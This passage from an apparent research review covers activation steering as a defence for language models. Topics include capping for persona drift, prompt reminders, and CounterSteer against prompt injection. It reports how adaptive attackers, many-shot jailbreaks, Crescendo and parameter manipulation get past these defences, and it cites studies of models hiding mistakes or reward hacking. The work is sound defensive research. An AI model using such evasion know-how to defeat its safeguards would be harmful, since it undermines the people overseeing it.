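A stronger test would have the simulated users from the drift experiment talk to the capped model and respond to what it wrote. A judge could then count harmful answers over hundreds of conversations. This would also show whether any harm from the cap builds up over many turns.

### When the position recovers but the behavior does not

Capping assumes that a model's position on the axis helps cause its behavior, and Lu's jailbreak results support this. But Ding and colleagues found a case in which moving the model back along the axis did not help. After a coding session with Qwen 3 32B, they added increasing multiples of Lu's axis at layer 32. The component along the axis rose back toward its normal value, but the score for answering like an assistant fell by 0.24 points instead of recovering.

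This experiment isn't a direct test of capping because it used activation addition at one middle layer, whereas Lu's group capped eight later layers and found that several were necessary. The score also measures only whether the model says it has a favorite programming language, which is fairly innocuous. The experiment did not include a fluency check, so the strongest edits may have made the answers worse in other ways.

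Still, the result is a reason not to use the projection as proof that a defence works. A cap guarantees a minimum component at the layers it edits, so measuring that component there will always indicate success, and the defender has to judge the model's answers instead.

### Anchors and reminders in the prompt

A developer can also respond to drift by adding text, which works on closed models because it needs no access to activations. Ding and colleagues tested an anchor of about 78 tokens, inserted once after the session. The anchor reminds the model it is an AI assistant without personal preferences, then shows it how to give a one-line command. The table gives the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions.

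| Text added to the context | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Unrelated exchange about unit conversion | 2.00 |
| Unrelated exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instruction, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The anchor raised the score almost to its maximum, but about a third to two thirds of a point of that gain would come from any short, orderly exchange. Repeating the instruction worked slightly better than the anchor. The test also favors both methods, because the reminder states that the model has no preferences and the judge gives higher scores to answers that say so. On four output formats that the anchor had not demonstrated, the model complied 82.1% of the time with no addition, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with an unrelated exchange, so the reminder about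 the assistant's identity added almost nothing there.

The anchor still kept the score near the maximum about 100 messages later, when the effect of repeating the session's original goal had largely worn off. A small amount of recent text had more influence than a much longer context, as it did when Chen and colleagues placed a single refusal at the end of a many-shot prompt.

Reminders were less effective in a study where drift did accumulate. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked four models to play students with ADHD in conversations with a friend. Judge models rated how strongly the symptoms came across, from 0 to 54. The researchers inserted reminders either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved too far from its starting value. Each reminder applied to a single reply. The table shows the results for 1,200 conversations of 28 turns.

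| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction written for the observed drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

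The best method used another model to compare the student's recent behavior with its earlier behavior and write a specific correction. Most of the remaining decline happened before the first correction could take effect. Waiting for drift before intervening worked no better overall than following a fixed schedule, so the content of the correction seems to have mattered more than its timing.

Leins and colleagues' results concern a character that the prompt assigned, not the default assistant. The decline may even be the model returning to its usual manner as the instruction to play a student receded. The results therefore give little reason to expect an assistant persona to fade at the same rate. They show that a generic reminder can slow drift without stopping it, and that "drift" covers processes with very different time courses.

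No study has compared capping with an anchor or a reminder on the same conversations. Until someone does, these prompt-level methods are the obvious baseline, because they take little effort and a developer can try them today. Like the vectors that Wu and colleagues subtracted, capping has the advantage of adding no text for a user to extract or override.

### Follow-up work and use in products

Other researchers have used the method, but none seems to have published an independent replication of the 60% result. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) rebuilt the axis in several languages and steered along it, mainly on Qwen3-32B. It reproduced some of its main trends on Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. If the assistant's position differs between languages, a floor calibrated on English answers could be too low in some languages and too high in others. No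 native speaker checked the study's machine translations or model judges, so the differences it found may partly come from how they were measured.

Researchers have also applied threshold-based edits to other problems. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) caps directions in a model's reasoning to discourage it from exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a floor to keep steered models writing coherent English.

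No company is publicly known to use capping in a product. Anthropic describes the original work as a study of open-weights models carried out through two research training programs, and Lu et al. (2026), in *Assistant Axis*, call putting such interventions into production an open challenge. Their models were well short of the frontier. They also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so it is unknown how the cap would affect a model that reasons at length before it answers. The closest to public use is their demonstration on the research website Neuronpedia, where visitors can chat with the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side.

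## Steering across many turns of a conversation

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from short prompts and choose its strength on similar prompts. In deployment, the vector has to work at both turn 1 and turn 20 of a conversation. But the conversation may change what the vector's direction represents, so that adding the same vector has a different effect. The effects of earlier steering also remain in the key-value cache and influence later tokens, so a strength that was right at the start may become too large.

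### When a direction changes its meaning

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction that separates true answers from false ones and tracked it as conversations progressed. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and showed the model each question with both possible answers. Then they recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a simple linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones. If φ is the classifier's score, the margin over a set of questions is

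margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

A positive margin means that true answers lie further along the direction than false ones. A negative margin means that the order has reversed.

A very short prompt was enough to reverse the direction for true answers. The user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. By the end, false answers to unrelated science questions scored higher on this direction than true ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

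One explanation is that the direction had always represented the answer that the situation called for, rather than truth. The researchers therefore trained a new classifier on examples that included opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify true answers both with and without them. They then replayed two longer conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Even with the new direction, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative in both conversations, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same.

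Gemma's answers changed in a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

A developer who checked the direction late in a conversation using only general facts would therefore find almost nothing wrong.

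The size of the change depended on the model's role in the text. Replaying a script by another author had about the same effect as a conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction flipped with the speaker. Science-fiction stories that the user had asked for caused much less change. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations follow the model's current role rather than a lasting change in what it believes.

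This result is a bad sign for defending against many-shot jailbreaking, which also relies on scripted assistant replies, although the study did not test that attack. The problem may be worse in larger models. The 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models showed similar reversals, but the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed.

The changes were partly reversible. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticized its earlier answers. The margin moved substantially back toward the true answers but did not become positive.

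### Why the same edit can then backfire

Suppose a defender uses short prompts to compute a vector that points from true answers to false ones, then subtracts it throughout the conversation. Subtraction always pushes the activations in the same direction, but the answers that lie in that direction can change during the conversation, so subtraction may no longer move the model toward true answers.

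| Point in the conversation | Left end | Right end | Effect of the push to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | True answer | False answer | The true answer becomes more likely |
| Later, if the direction stops separating the answers | Both answers mixed | Both answers mixed | No useful effect, but the side effects remain |
| Later, if the direction has reversed | False answer | True answer | The false answer becomes more likely |

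In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, a change of meaning makes *a*, the effect of each unit of steering strength, depend on the conversation. In the worked example, *a* was 2, so an edit of strength −3 lowered the log-odds of the unwanted answer by 6. If *a* falls to −1, the same edit raises them by 3, and a stronger edit raises them further. A threshold doesn't help either, because in the last row of the table, an edit that acts only on activations too far to the right would leave the false answer's activation unchanged and push the true answer's toward it.

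Lampinen and colleagues observed one such reversal. They couldn't steer with the factuality direction because they had measured it after the answer was already in the text, so they fitted another direction at the token just before the answer. Steering with this direction pushed the model toward "yes" on short prompts and after the consciousness conversation, but made it answer "no" more often after the chakra conversation.

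The evidence is one reversal in two conversations, for a direction that controls yes-or-no answers rather than refusal or harmfulness. It shows that steering can backfire in a long context, but not how often. A reversal also differs from the drift toward benign requests that Chen and colleagues measured. A stronger push can correct drift along a direction whose meaning is unchanged, but it does more harm if the meaning has reversed. The component along the direction isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a defender would have to steer at several points in long conversations and check that the answers change in the right way each time.

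### Editing only the tokens below a threshold

The best multi-turn evidence in favor of steering comes from Herbster and colleagues, whose honesty direction kept working after fine-tuning. They compared a fixed edit with the two threshold edits from that experiment. If ρ is an activation's component along the direction d, and τ is the point where their classifier switches from dishonest to honest, the three edits are

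Fixed: h′ = h + αv

Target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)d, if ρ < τ

Mirror: h′ = h + 2α(τ − ρ)d, if ρ < τ

The last two leave the activation unchanged if ρ is at or above τ. The vector v points along d, and its length is the gap between the average honest and dishonest components. The target s is the average honest component plus α standard deviations.

Activation capping moves a component only as far as the threshold, while both threshold edits move it past. If the threshold τ is 5, the mirror edit raises a component of 2 to 8 when α is 1, and to 26 when α is 4, the strength used for honesty. Even when α is 4, it raises a component of 4.9 only to 5.7, because 4.9 is so close to the threshold. The target edit would move components of 2 and 4.9 to the same value.

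A malicious system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B either to hide a mistake it had made or to be dismissive toward a user in distress. A judge model scored single replies from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and, separately, for coherence. The table gives coherence in parentheses.

| System prompt and edit | Honesty, all tokens edited | Honesty, only the reply edited | Compassion, all tokens edited | Compassion, only the reply edited |
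|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, fixed | 75 (89) | 38 (91) | 78 (87) | 62 (93) |
| Malicious, target | 77 (87) | 42 (89) | 75 (91) | 62 (94) |
| Malicious, mirror | 62 (89) | 42 (91) | 71 (95) | 62 (94) |

Without steering, the model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion under the malicious prompts, compared with 93 and 81 under well-meaning ones. So steering recovered most of the lost compassion and a good part of the lost honesty.

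Editing activations in the prompt as well as the reply made a large difference, especially for honesty, and the same was true on Qwen3.6-27B. This is probably because the edit weakens the malicious instruction in the cache before the reply begins. The finding qualifies the encouraging result from Wu and colleagues, who suppressed formatting habits by editing little more than the answer. Hiding a mistake may depend more on the instructions in the prompt than formatting habits do.

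In the longer tests, an unsteered copy of the model played the user. In 20 conversations of five turns, the assistant had caused a serious failure, such as publishing a live access key, and the user asked about a different hidden aspect of it each turn. In 40 conversations of ten turns, the user was distressed and wanted support. All three edits kept restoring honesty or compassion across turns.

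The edits differed more in text quality. Replies stayed coherent in the five-turn conversations, but the fixed edit made the model reuse the most material from earlier turns. The mirror edit caused the least reuse, about as much as in an unsteered model with an honest prompt. Over ten turns, only the fixed edit lowered coherence. With that edit, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9. It rose less with the target edit and stayed stable with the mirror edit.

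On Llama, many neutral tokens fell below the honesty threshold, so the target edit changed them too, and the MMLU score dropped from 82.2 to 65.8. The mirror edit changes such tokens less because they lie close to the threshold, and the score with it was 78.9. On Qwen, the target edit for honesty lowered the score by less than one point.

The malicious instruction came at the start of these conversations, and the user's later messages asked for the truth or for comfort, which if anything made the right behavior more likely. The results therefore show that an edit can keep working for five or ten turns, but not that it would work against a user who adds pressure at every turn, as in Crescendo.

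### How edits build up in the cache

The repetition under the fixed edit may come from edited tokens building up in the cache. The edit shifts each new token's activations directly, and attention to the cache adds part of the shifts applied to earlier tokens. Few cached tokens are edited early in the conversation, but by turn 20 almost all of them may be. For example, if the defender tuned the edit to move each activation by 3 and attention to edited tokens adds another 1, the activation moves by 4.

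A threshold doesn't measure this excess when the edit acts at a single layer, as in Herbster and colleagues' tests. Cached edits affect only the layers above, so the component at the edited layer reflects them only through the text they helped produce. The mirror edit probably causes less repetition simply because it changes fewer tokens, and most of them by less. Caps on several successive layers could respond to some of the excess, because the upper caps act on activations that already include it.

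A longer test, of 20 turns, comes from Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They start from the problem that a difference of averages can pick up incidental features of the examples, such as their topic or style, which steering then adds to every token along with the intended concept. Their vector is

v = P(μ_target − μ_all)

where μ_target is the average activation for the target concept and μ_all is the average over all the concepts in the set. The projection P keeps only the directions along which the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the score of the unprojected vector fell by 46%, while that of the projected one fell by 12%.

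The multi-turn test used 30 conversations per method to steer Qwen3-8B toward five harmless concepts, including islands and mathematical operations. The settings were chosen on the first turn and kept fixed. A judge model checked whether each reply contained the concept and was fluent. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three.

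| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering (difference of averages) | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Linear-AcT (rescales and shifts activations) | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| New method | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

Ordinary steering failed because the text lost fluency. The concept still appeared as often at the end of the conversation as at the beginning, so there is no sign here that the direction changed its meaning. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but the concept gradually disappeared. The new method did best on the combined measure, although its fluency also fell, by 15 points. Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations of more than 20 turns may need an edit that weakens over time.

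This test measured how often a concept came up in harmless conversation and did not measure safety. A defender doesn't want refusal to appear in every reply the way islands did here, and a vector that can keep a subject in the conversation may not be able to keep harmful content out. The comparison is also weak evidence about gentler versions of ordinary steering, because only 65% of the replies under the version tested were fluent even at the start. A weaker edit might have lasted longer but expressed the concept less often.

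Xenos and colleagues attribute the collapse of ordinary steering to repetition loops caused by the persistent cache. But their test doesn't separate the effect of the cached edits from the effect of the text. Once a model has repeated itself for several turns, the repetitive text alone could cause more repetition. One way to separate the two effects would be to rebuild the cache from the text before each turn, without the old edits, and see whether the loops stop.

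### Edits that did not build up

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found almost no accumulation in a similar check within single answers. The method shortens a model's written reasoning by making it recheck its work less often. It adds one fixed vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. These edits were large on Qwen3-1.7B, where each added vector was as long as the activation it changed.

The effect did not fade over the answer. Without steering, the share of paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait" rose from 16% in the first five paragraphs to 47% in the 31st to 50th. With steering, the share never exceeded 0.5%. Adding a random vector of the same length in the same places barely changed the unsteered pattern. The steered answers did not become more repetitive as they went on.

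To measure the cache's effect directly, Vitenko ran the same text of 789 steered answers through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. The tokens right after an edit became much more or less likely, as intended. Of all other tokens, which the edits could affect only through the cache, 99.1% changed in probability by less than 20%.

VERS edits only 3–5% of tokens, while the ordinary steering in the 20-turn test edits every generated token. Accumulation may therefore depend on how many tokens a defender edits. But the two tests also differ in model, task and steering direction, and VERS was tested on single mathematics answers rather than conversations. Varying the share of edited tokens in the same set of conversations would test this explanation.

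A defender who wants to edit activations at only a few tokens must know which tokens matter. Paragraph breaks are a natural place to edit when the goal is to prevent a new round of checking. For refusal, the place might be the start of each reply, where Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed a model's predictions most. But Herbster and colleagues got much weaker honesty when they left the prompt's activations unedited, so editing only a few tokens may avoid damage without removing enough of the hostile context's influence.

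### Models that correct for steering

Longer outputs also give a model more opportunity to counteract an edit. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) steered models toward unrelated topics while they explained everyday and technical subjects. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a question about probability by discussing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on the right subject while the steering was still on.

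Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and did better than its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of improved answers from 3.8% to 14.8%.

Off-topic text alone seems to be enough to cause these restarts, so they are not good evidence that the model detects the edit itself. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and nearly always successfully. After a natural restart, the steered model's answers improved more than twice as much as when it was given an on-topic passage of the same length, so something besides the recent text seems to help it stay on the subject.

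McKenzie and colleagues warn that this behavior could interfere with beneficial steering as well as with attacks. In a many-shot jailbreak, the context contains hundreds of compliant answers, so a steered refusal doesn't fit it. If a model corrects whatever doesn't fit its context, it might drop the refusal and comply again. No one seems to have tested this. In these experiments, the model was returning to the user's question, which its training also favors.

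Larger models may also have a narrower range of steering strengths that change behavior without ruining the output. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a small experiment that tried to make Gemma 3 models give a wrong answer about a bird. The larger models became incoherent before they gave that answer. This is weak evidence, because the test used very few questions and a simple steering vector, and overriding a well-known fact may be unusually difficult.

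Detecting an activation edit doesn't by itself protect a model from it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of these vectors with no false alarms, while the original models detected at most about 8%. Yet in tests on five of the models, steering toward a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the detection training, partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

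## Attackers who know the defence

In almost all the tests so far, researchers chose the attacks before they switched on the defence. A real attacker can see an attempt fail and try something else. Against a fixed edit, the simplest change is to lengthen the context, but an attacker can also look for new wordings or target the edited direction.

### Why static tests mislead

Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. The success rate rose above 90% against most of them. It rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against two defences that mark or repeat the trusted part of a prompt, and from 2% to 96% against a third, which fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions.

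None of the 12 defences edits activations while the model runs. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content, and the adapted attack succeeded against it every time. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked a representation-based defence whose reported attack success rate was 0%, and succeeded in up to 53.4% of attempts. Their successor to that defence detects jailbreaks rather than editing activations, and the best attack on it succeeded in 7% of attempts.

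Static tests mislead partly because the test attacks resemble the ones the designers worked with. Russinovich reports a small example from the development of CounterSteer. On development data, an alternative version cut the success rate of one type of attack from 12.6% to 6.3%. On 24 fresh examples, the attack succeeded 16.7% of the time against this version and 4.2% against the version it was meant to replace. These attacks were still static, so an attacker trying to exploit the difference could presumably have made it larger.

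### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the attacker knows the details of the edit, including its direction, layers and strength. The evaluators must also check that the model still performs its normal tasks, and state the attacker's budget. The budget matters because if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts will succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

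The quality of the search matters as much as its length. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduced an automated attacker that rewrites injected text based on how the target agent responds. Against a text filter called DataFilter, AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the best earlier attack with the same budget. Testing with only the earlier attacks would have made the filter look much safer than it was.

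For attacks that unfold over a conversation, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the defence, and whether the conversation resets between attempts. Evaluations should also state whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker has to complete a whole harmful task.

A defence that passes all these tests may still be insecure. In Nasr and colleagues' study, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in every case.

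### How CounterSteer finds its direction

CounterSteer, which protects agents against indirect prompt injection, has faced a much wider range of adaptive attackers than the refusal-steering defences. For each model, Russinovich looks for a direction that represents treating a piece of text as an instruction to follow. The recipe has five steps:

1. Build pairs of episodes that differ in one factor, such as how much authority the injected instruction claims, what it asks for, or whether the user has told the agent to follow instructions in the text.
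2. At each layer, average the activations over injected text that the model obeyed and over injected text that it resisted, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Rank the resulting directions by two checks. Directions computed from separate parts of the data should agree, and a direction should still separate obeyed from resisted text at a level of claimed authority left out of the calculation.
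4. Test whether the direction affects behavior. Subtracting it must make the model obey fewer injections, and adding it must make the model obey more, while the model keeps doing its work.
5. Recompute the surviving direction from the full set of samples, then choose the layers and strength, rejecting any setting at which the model stops acting.

The fourth step eliminated directions that looked good in the third. One of them separated the attacks cleanly, but steering with it left the success rate at about 30%. By contrast, adding the direction chosen for Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. On four of the five models, steering could both raise and lower the success rate. On Gemma-4-31B, every attack in the test succeeded without steering, so adding the direction could not raise the rate.

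### An edit that is always on

CounterSteer changes an activation h at a chosen layer to

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the unit vector for the direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the component along d in the data used to find d. The strength α was between 5 and 12 in the final versions. The rest of the formula restores the activation's original length.

For example, let h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3. Subtracting ασd from h gives (0, 4), which has length 4, and rescaling it to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5).

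Russinovich applies this edit at three layers to every token of a tool result as the model processes it. The system prompt, the user's message and the model's own output stay unedited.

An attacker can defeat a defence that acts only on hostile-looking text by making the text look harmless. CounterSteer edits harmless and poisoned emails in the same way, so disguising the text does not prevent the edit. The server only needs to know where the tool result begins and ends.

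A comparison with AGRI, a defence that acts only when a detector fires, gives mixed support for CounterSteer's design. On Qwen3-30B, the AutoDojo attacker succeeded in 18.8% of attacks against CounterSteer and 41.1% against AGRI. On gpt-oss-20b, AGRI did slightly better, allowing 14.3% of attacks to CounterSteer's 17.5%, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks with AGRI. The model often followed the injection even after AGRI's detector had correctly fired, so AGRI's failures don't show that attackers evaded the detector.

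An edit that is always on also affects every document that contains no attack. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks such as banking and travel, the five models kept 93–100% of their usual performance when there was no attack. Performance dropped more when gpt-oss-20b had to reason about text inside the edited region. Its MMLU score fell from 81.0% to 70.2% and its IFEval score from 67.2% to 52.0%, while its GSM8K score didn't change. In an earlier test, random vectors of the same size reduced performance on ordinary tasks at least as much as the chosen direction, so much of the damage probably comes from the size of the added vector.

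### Results against each attacker

CounterSteer reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 10–49%, depending on the model, to 0.6–7.9%. The table shows the results for the other attackers, with gpt-oss-20b as the target unless another model is listed.

| Attacker | What the attacker uses | No defence | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo, six rounds | The defended agent's responses | 67.3% | 17.5% |
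| AutoDojo, Qwen3-30B | The same | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| AutoDojo, Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 37.7% | 30.7% |
| Search over 24 wordings, unwanted tool call | The defended agent's responses | Not measured | 3 of 18 |
| Search over 24 wordings, changed argument | The same | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Optimization with a rebuilt vector | The published recipe and the model's weights | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Optimization with the exact vector | The vector, its strength and the model's weights | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
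| Replayed human attacks | Texts that had beaten other defended models | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |

AutoDojo is the most realistic of these attackers because it works directly against the defended agent. CounterSteer cut AutoDojo's success rate by about three quarters on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, but by less than a fifth on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama agent completed only about a quarter of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, so its result is weaker evidence about capable agents. Russinovich ran no adaptive tests on the other two models, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air.

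On gpt-oss-20b, the four texts that AutoDojo starts with accounted for 14.7% of the remaining 17.5%, so six rounds of rewriting added less than three percentage points. Three defences that only add text to the prompt allowed between 47% and 59% of the attacks. Two filters matched CounterSteer, but they roughly halved the number of tasks completed in AgentDojo tests without an attack. It is unknown what AutoDojo would achieve with more rounds, and *AutoDojo* expects the attack to succeed more often when a more capable model does the rewriting.

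The attacker who knew the exact vector had the most information but may not have used the best search method. This attack used gradients, which show how each change to the text would affect the model's output. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable against language models and recommend searching over text directly. The test also had only 52 examples, so its result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%. The same kind of attack on Qwen3-30B was inconclusive.

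An attacker could use the vector to look for harmful text whose activations have only a small component along it, but this remains untested. Russinovich did test another weakness that follows from the formula, which is that the same push turns a longer activation by a smaller angle. In the example, the edit turns (3, 4) by 37 degrees but would turn (6, 8), which points the same way, by only 16. Weakening the edit to the same degree as a 25% increase in length would have raised the success rate of one attack from 9.6% to 59.6%. However, none of the rewritten texts lengthened the relevant activations by more than 1%.

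The replayed human attacks came from a public contest against other models, so they were not adapted to CounterSteer. Only 128 of the 2,052 attacks worked on the undefended model, and CounterSteer stopped all 128. The other 1,924 provide little evidence about CounterSteer because they failed even without it.

The search over wordings produced an unwanted tool call in 3 of 18 cases, and only 0.7% of individual attempts succeeded. But most of the wordings were of the same kinds that Russinovich had used to find the direction, so the test favors the defence.

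### Changing an argument in a legitimate call

CounterSteer is much weaker against what Russinovich calls parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the call the user wanted but fills in a value the attacker chose. For example, an agent might make a requested payment to the wrong account.

CounterSteer held against this attack in only 5 of 18 cases. In the other 13, according to the results section, at least one of the 24 wordings succeeded. The abstract's phrase "only partially resisted (13 of 18)" could be misread as meaning that CounterSteer stopped 13.

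Without a defence, the search succeeded in all 18 cases. CounterSteer reduced the success rate of individual attempts from 70.8% to 30.3%, but an attacker with 24 attempts still usually succeeded. Under a stricter criterion, which requires the agent to deliver the attacker's exact text, the search succeeded in one case. SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, failed in only one case even under the looser criterion, but its training data included the same kinds of wording.

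The weakness probably arises because the model adopts the attacker's value too late. Russinovich trained linear classifiers on the activations to predict whether the model would adopt that value. On the injected text, they scored 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did no better at the end of the prompt, but scored between 0.82 and 0.90 once the model was writing the value. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning first and adopted the value later.

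Also editing the model's own output as it wrote did not solve the problem. 4 of 65 static attacks succeeded instead of 5, and the search over wordings still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases. Russinovich recommends a separate control that checks where each argument came from.

CounterSteer also doesn't cover tasks where the user has told the agent to follow instructions in a document. These were 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases. On gpt-oss-20b, static attacks got past the defence only on these tasks, and all 141 scored attacks on other tasks failed.

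### From retrieved text to the user's own text

A many-shot prompt lacks the boundary that CounterSteer relies on. The invented dialogue and the final request are both part of the user's message, which the edit does not change. Extending the edit to that message would weaken the user's legitimate instructions along with the attack. A server could edit only the invented dialogue, but it would need a detector to find it, and an attacker could try to evade that detector.

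CounterSteer's direction may also be the wrong one for many-shot attacks. It suppresses the tendency to treat text as an instruction, but many-shot examples work by demonstration and need not contain any instruction to the model. Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship vectors addressed a similar confusion about where text comes from, and they did not work against many-shot jailbreaking.

In a drifting conversation, the model writes about half of the text, and CounterSteer does not edit that half. Russinovich tried attacks that passed the injected instruction through the model's earlier reply. They failed in all 18 cases even without a defence, so it is unknown whether CounterSteer would stop a version that worked.

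The method should carry over better than the specific vector. Before relying on a direction found in long prompts, a researcher could apply the same two-way test and check that the model still works. The results also support correcting the model's activations as it reads hostile text, at least when the behavior depends on how the model represents that text.

### A defence-aware attack on an image model

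A second adaptive test involves a model that accepts images as well as text. Adding an image can make such a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, measure how the image changes the activation at the last token and remove the part of that change that points toward compliance.

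They compute a direction d from the average activation for refused requests to the average for successful jailbreaks. They then run each new request with and without its image:

s = (h_with − h_without)·d

If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole change, the edit subtracts s·d from the activation. Suppose d = (1, 0) and the image changes the activation by (3, 4). Then s is 3 and the length of the change is 5, so the ratio is 0.6 and the edit removes the 3 and keeps the 4. The edit would not alter a change of (0.5, 5), because the ratio is only about 0.1.

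The adaptive attacker had full access to the model, the directions, the threshold and the editing rule. The test used 100 harmful requests and one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. An attack designed without knowledge of the defence succeeded 79% of the time on the undefended model and 12% of the time on the defended one. Three versions designed with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 14%, 6% and 12% of the time.

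Knowing the defence gave the attacker almost no advantage, but this may be because the search for attacks was weak. The version that reached only 6% was clearly not the best available, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the original attack, which achieved 12%. A better attacker might exceed 14%, the best result of this search.

The method suggests a similar edit for long contexts. A server could run the model on the final request with and without the preceding text, compare the activations, and remove the part of the difference that points toward compliance. Like a cap, the edit would make a larger correction when the shift is larger. But the server would have to identify where the final request begins, and many legitimate requests make no sense without the earlier text. Wei and colleagues did not test their defence on text-only jailbreaks.

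### Attackers who adapt over several turns

te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, tested an internal edit against a conversational attacker who knew about it. Their defence applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. MASCing adds fixed numbers to the router's scores so that it favors experts associated with safe answers. It therefore changes which parts of the model run, rather than adding a vector to the residual stream. Like CounterSteer, it acts only while the model reads the prompt.

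The attacker was the language model GPT-4.1, running a version of Crescendo. It was told that a fixed edit was in place but not which experts the edit favored. For each of 100 harmful requests, it had five separate attempts of up to ten rounds, and one harmful reply counted as success. Across three models, the defence raised the share of requests that the models withstood from 30.7% to 74.3%. Across all seven models in the study, it raised refusals of harmless prompts by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

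With the defence on, the same three models withstood 86.0% of prewritten conversations. The drop to 74.3% against the adaptive attacker is in the expected direction, but it doesn't reliably measure the effect of adaptation, because the two tests used different requests and only the adaptive attacker had five attempts. That attacker succeeded on about a quarter of the harmful requests within ten rounds without knowing the exact edit.

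Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested edits against attackers who respond to the model's replies but know nothing about the defence. They trained one edit on AI-written stories and advice that illustrate the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and another on similar documents without that ethical content. The difference between the two edits is the defence:

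h′ = h + α[f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

Here f_C comes from the constitution documents and f_K from the control documents. Each has the form f(h) = max(0, w·h + b)·v, so it adds nothing when w·h + b is negative and adds v scaled by w·h + b when it is positive. Another version changes the weights instead.

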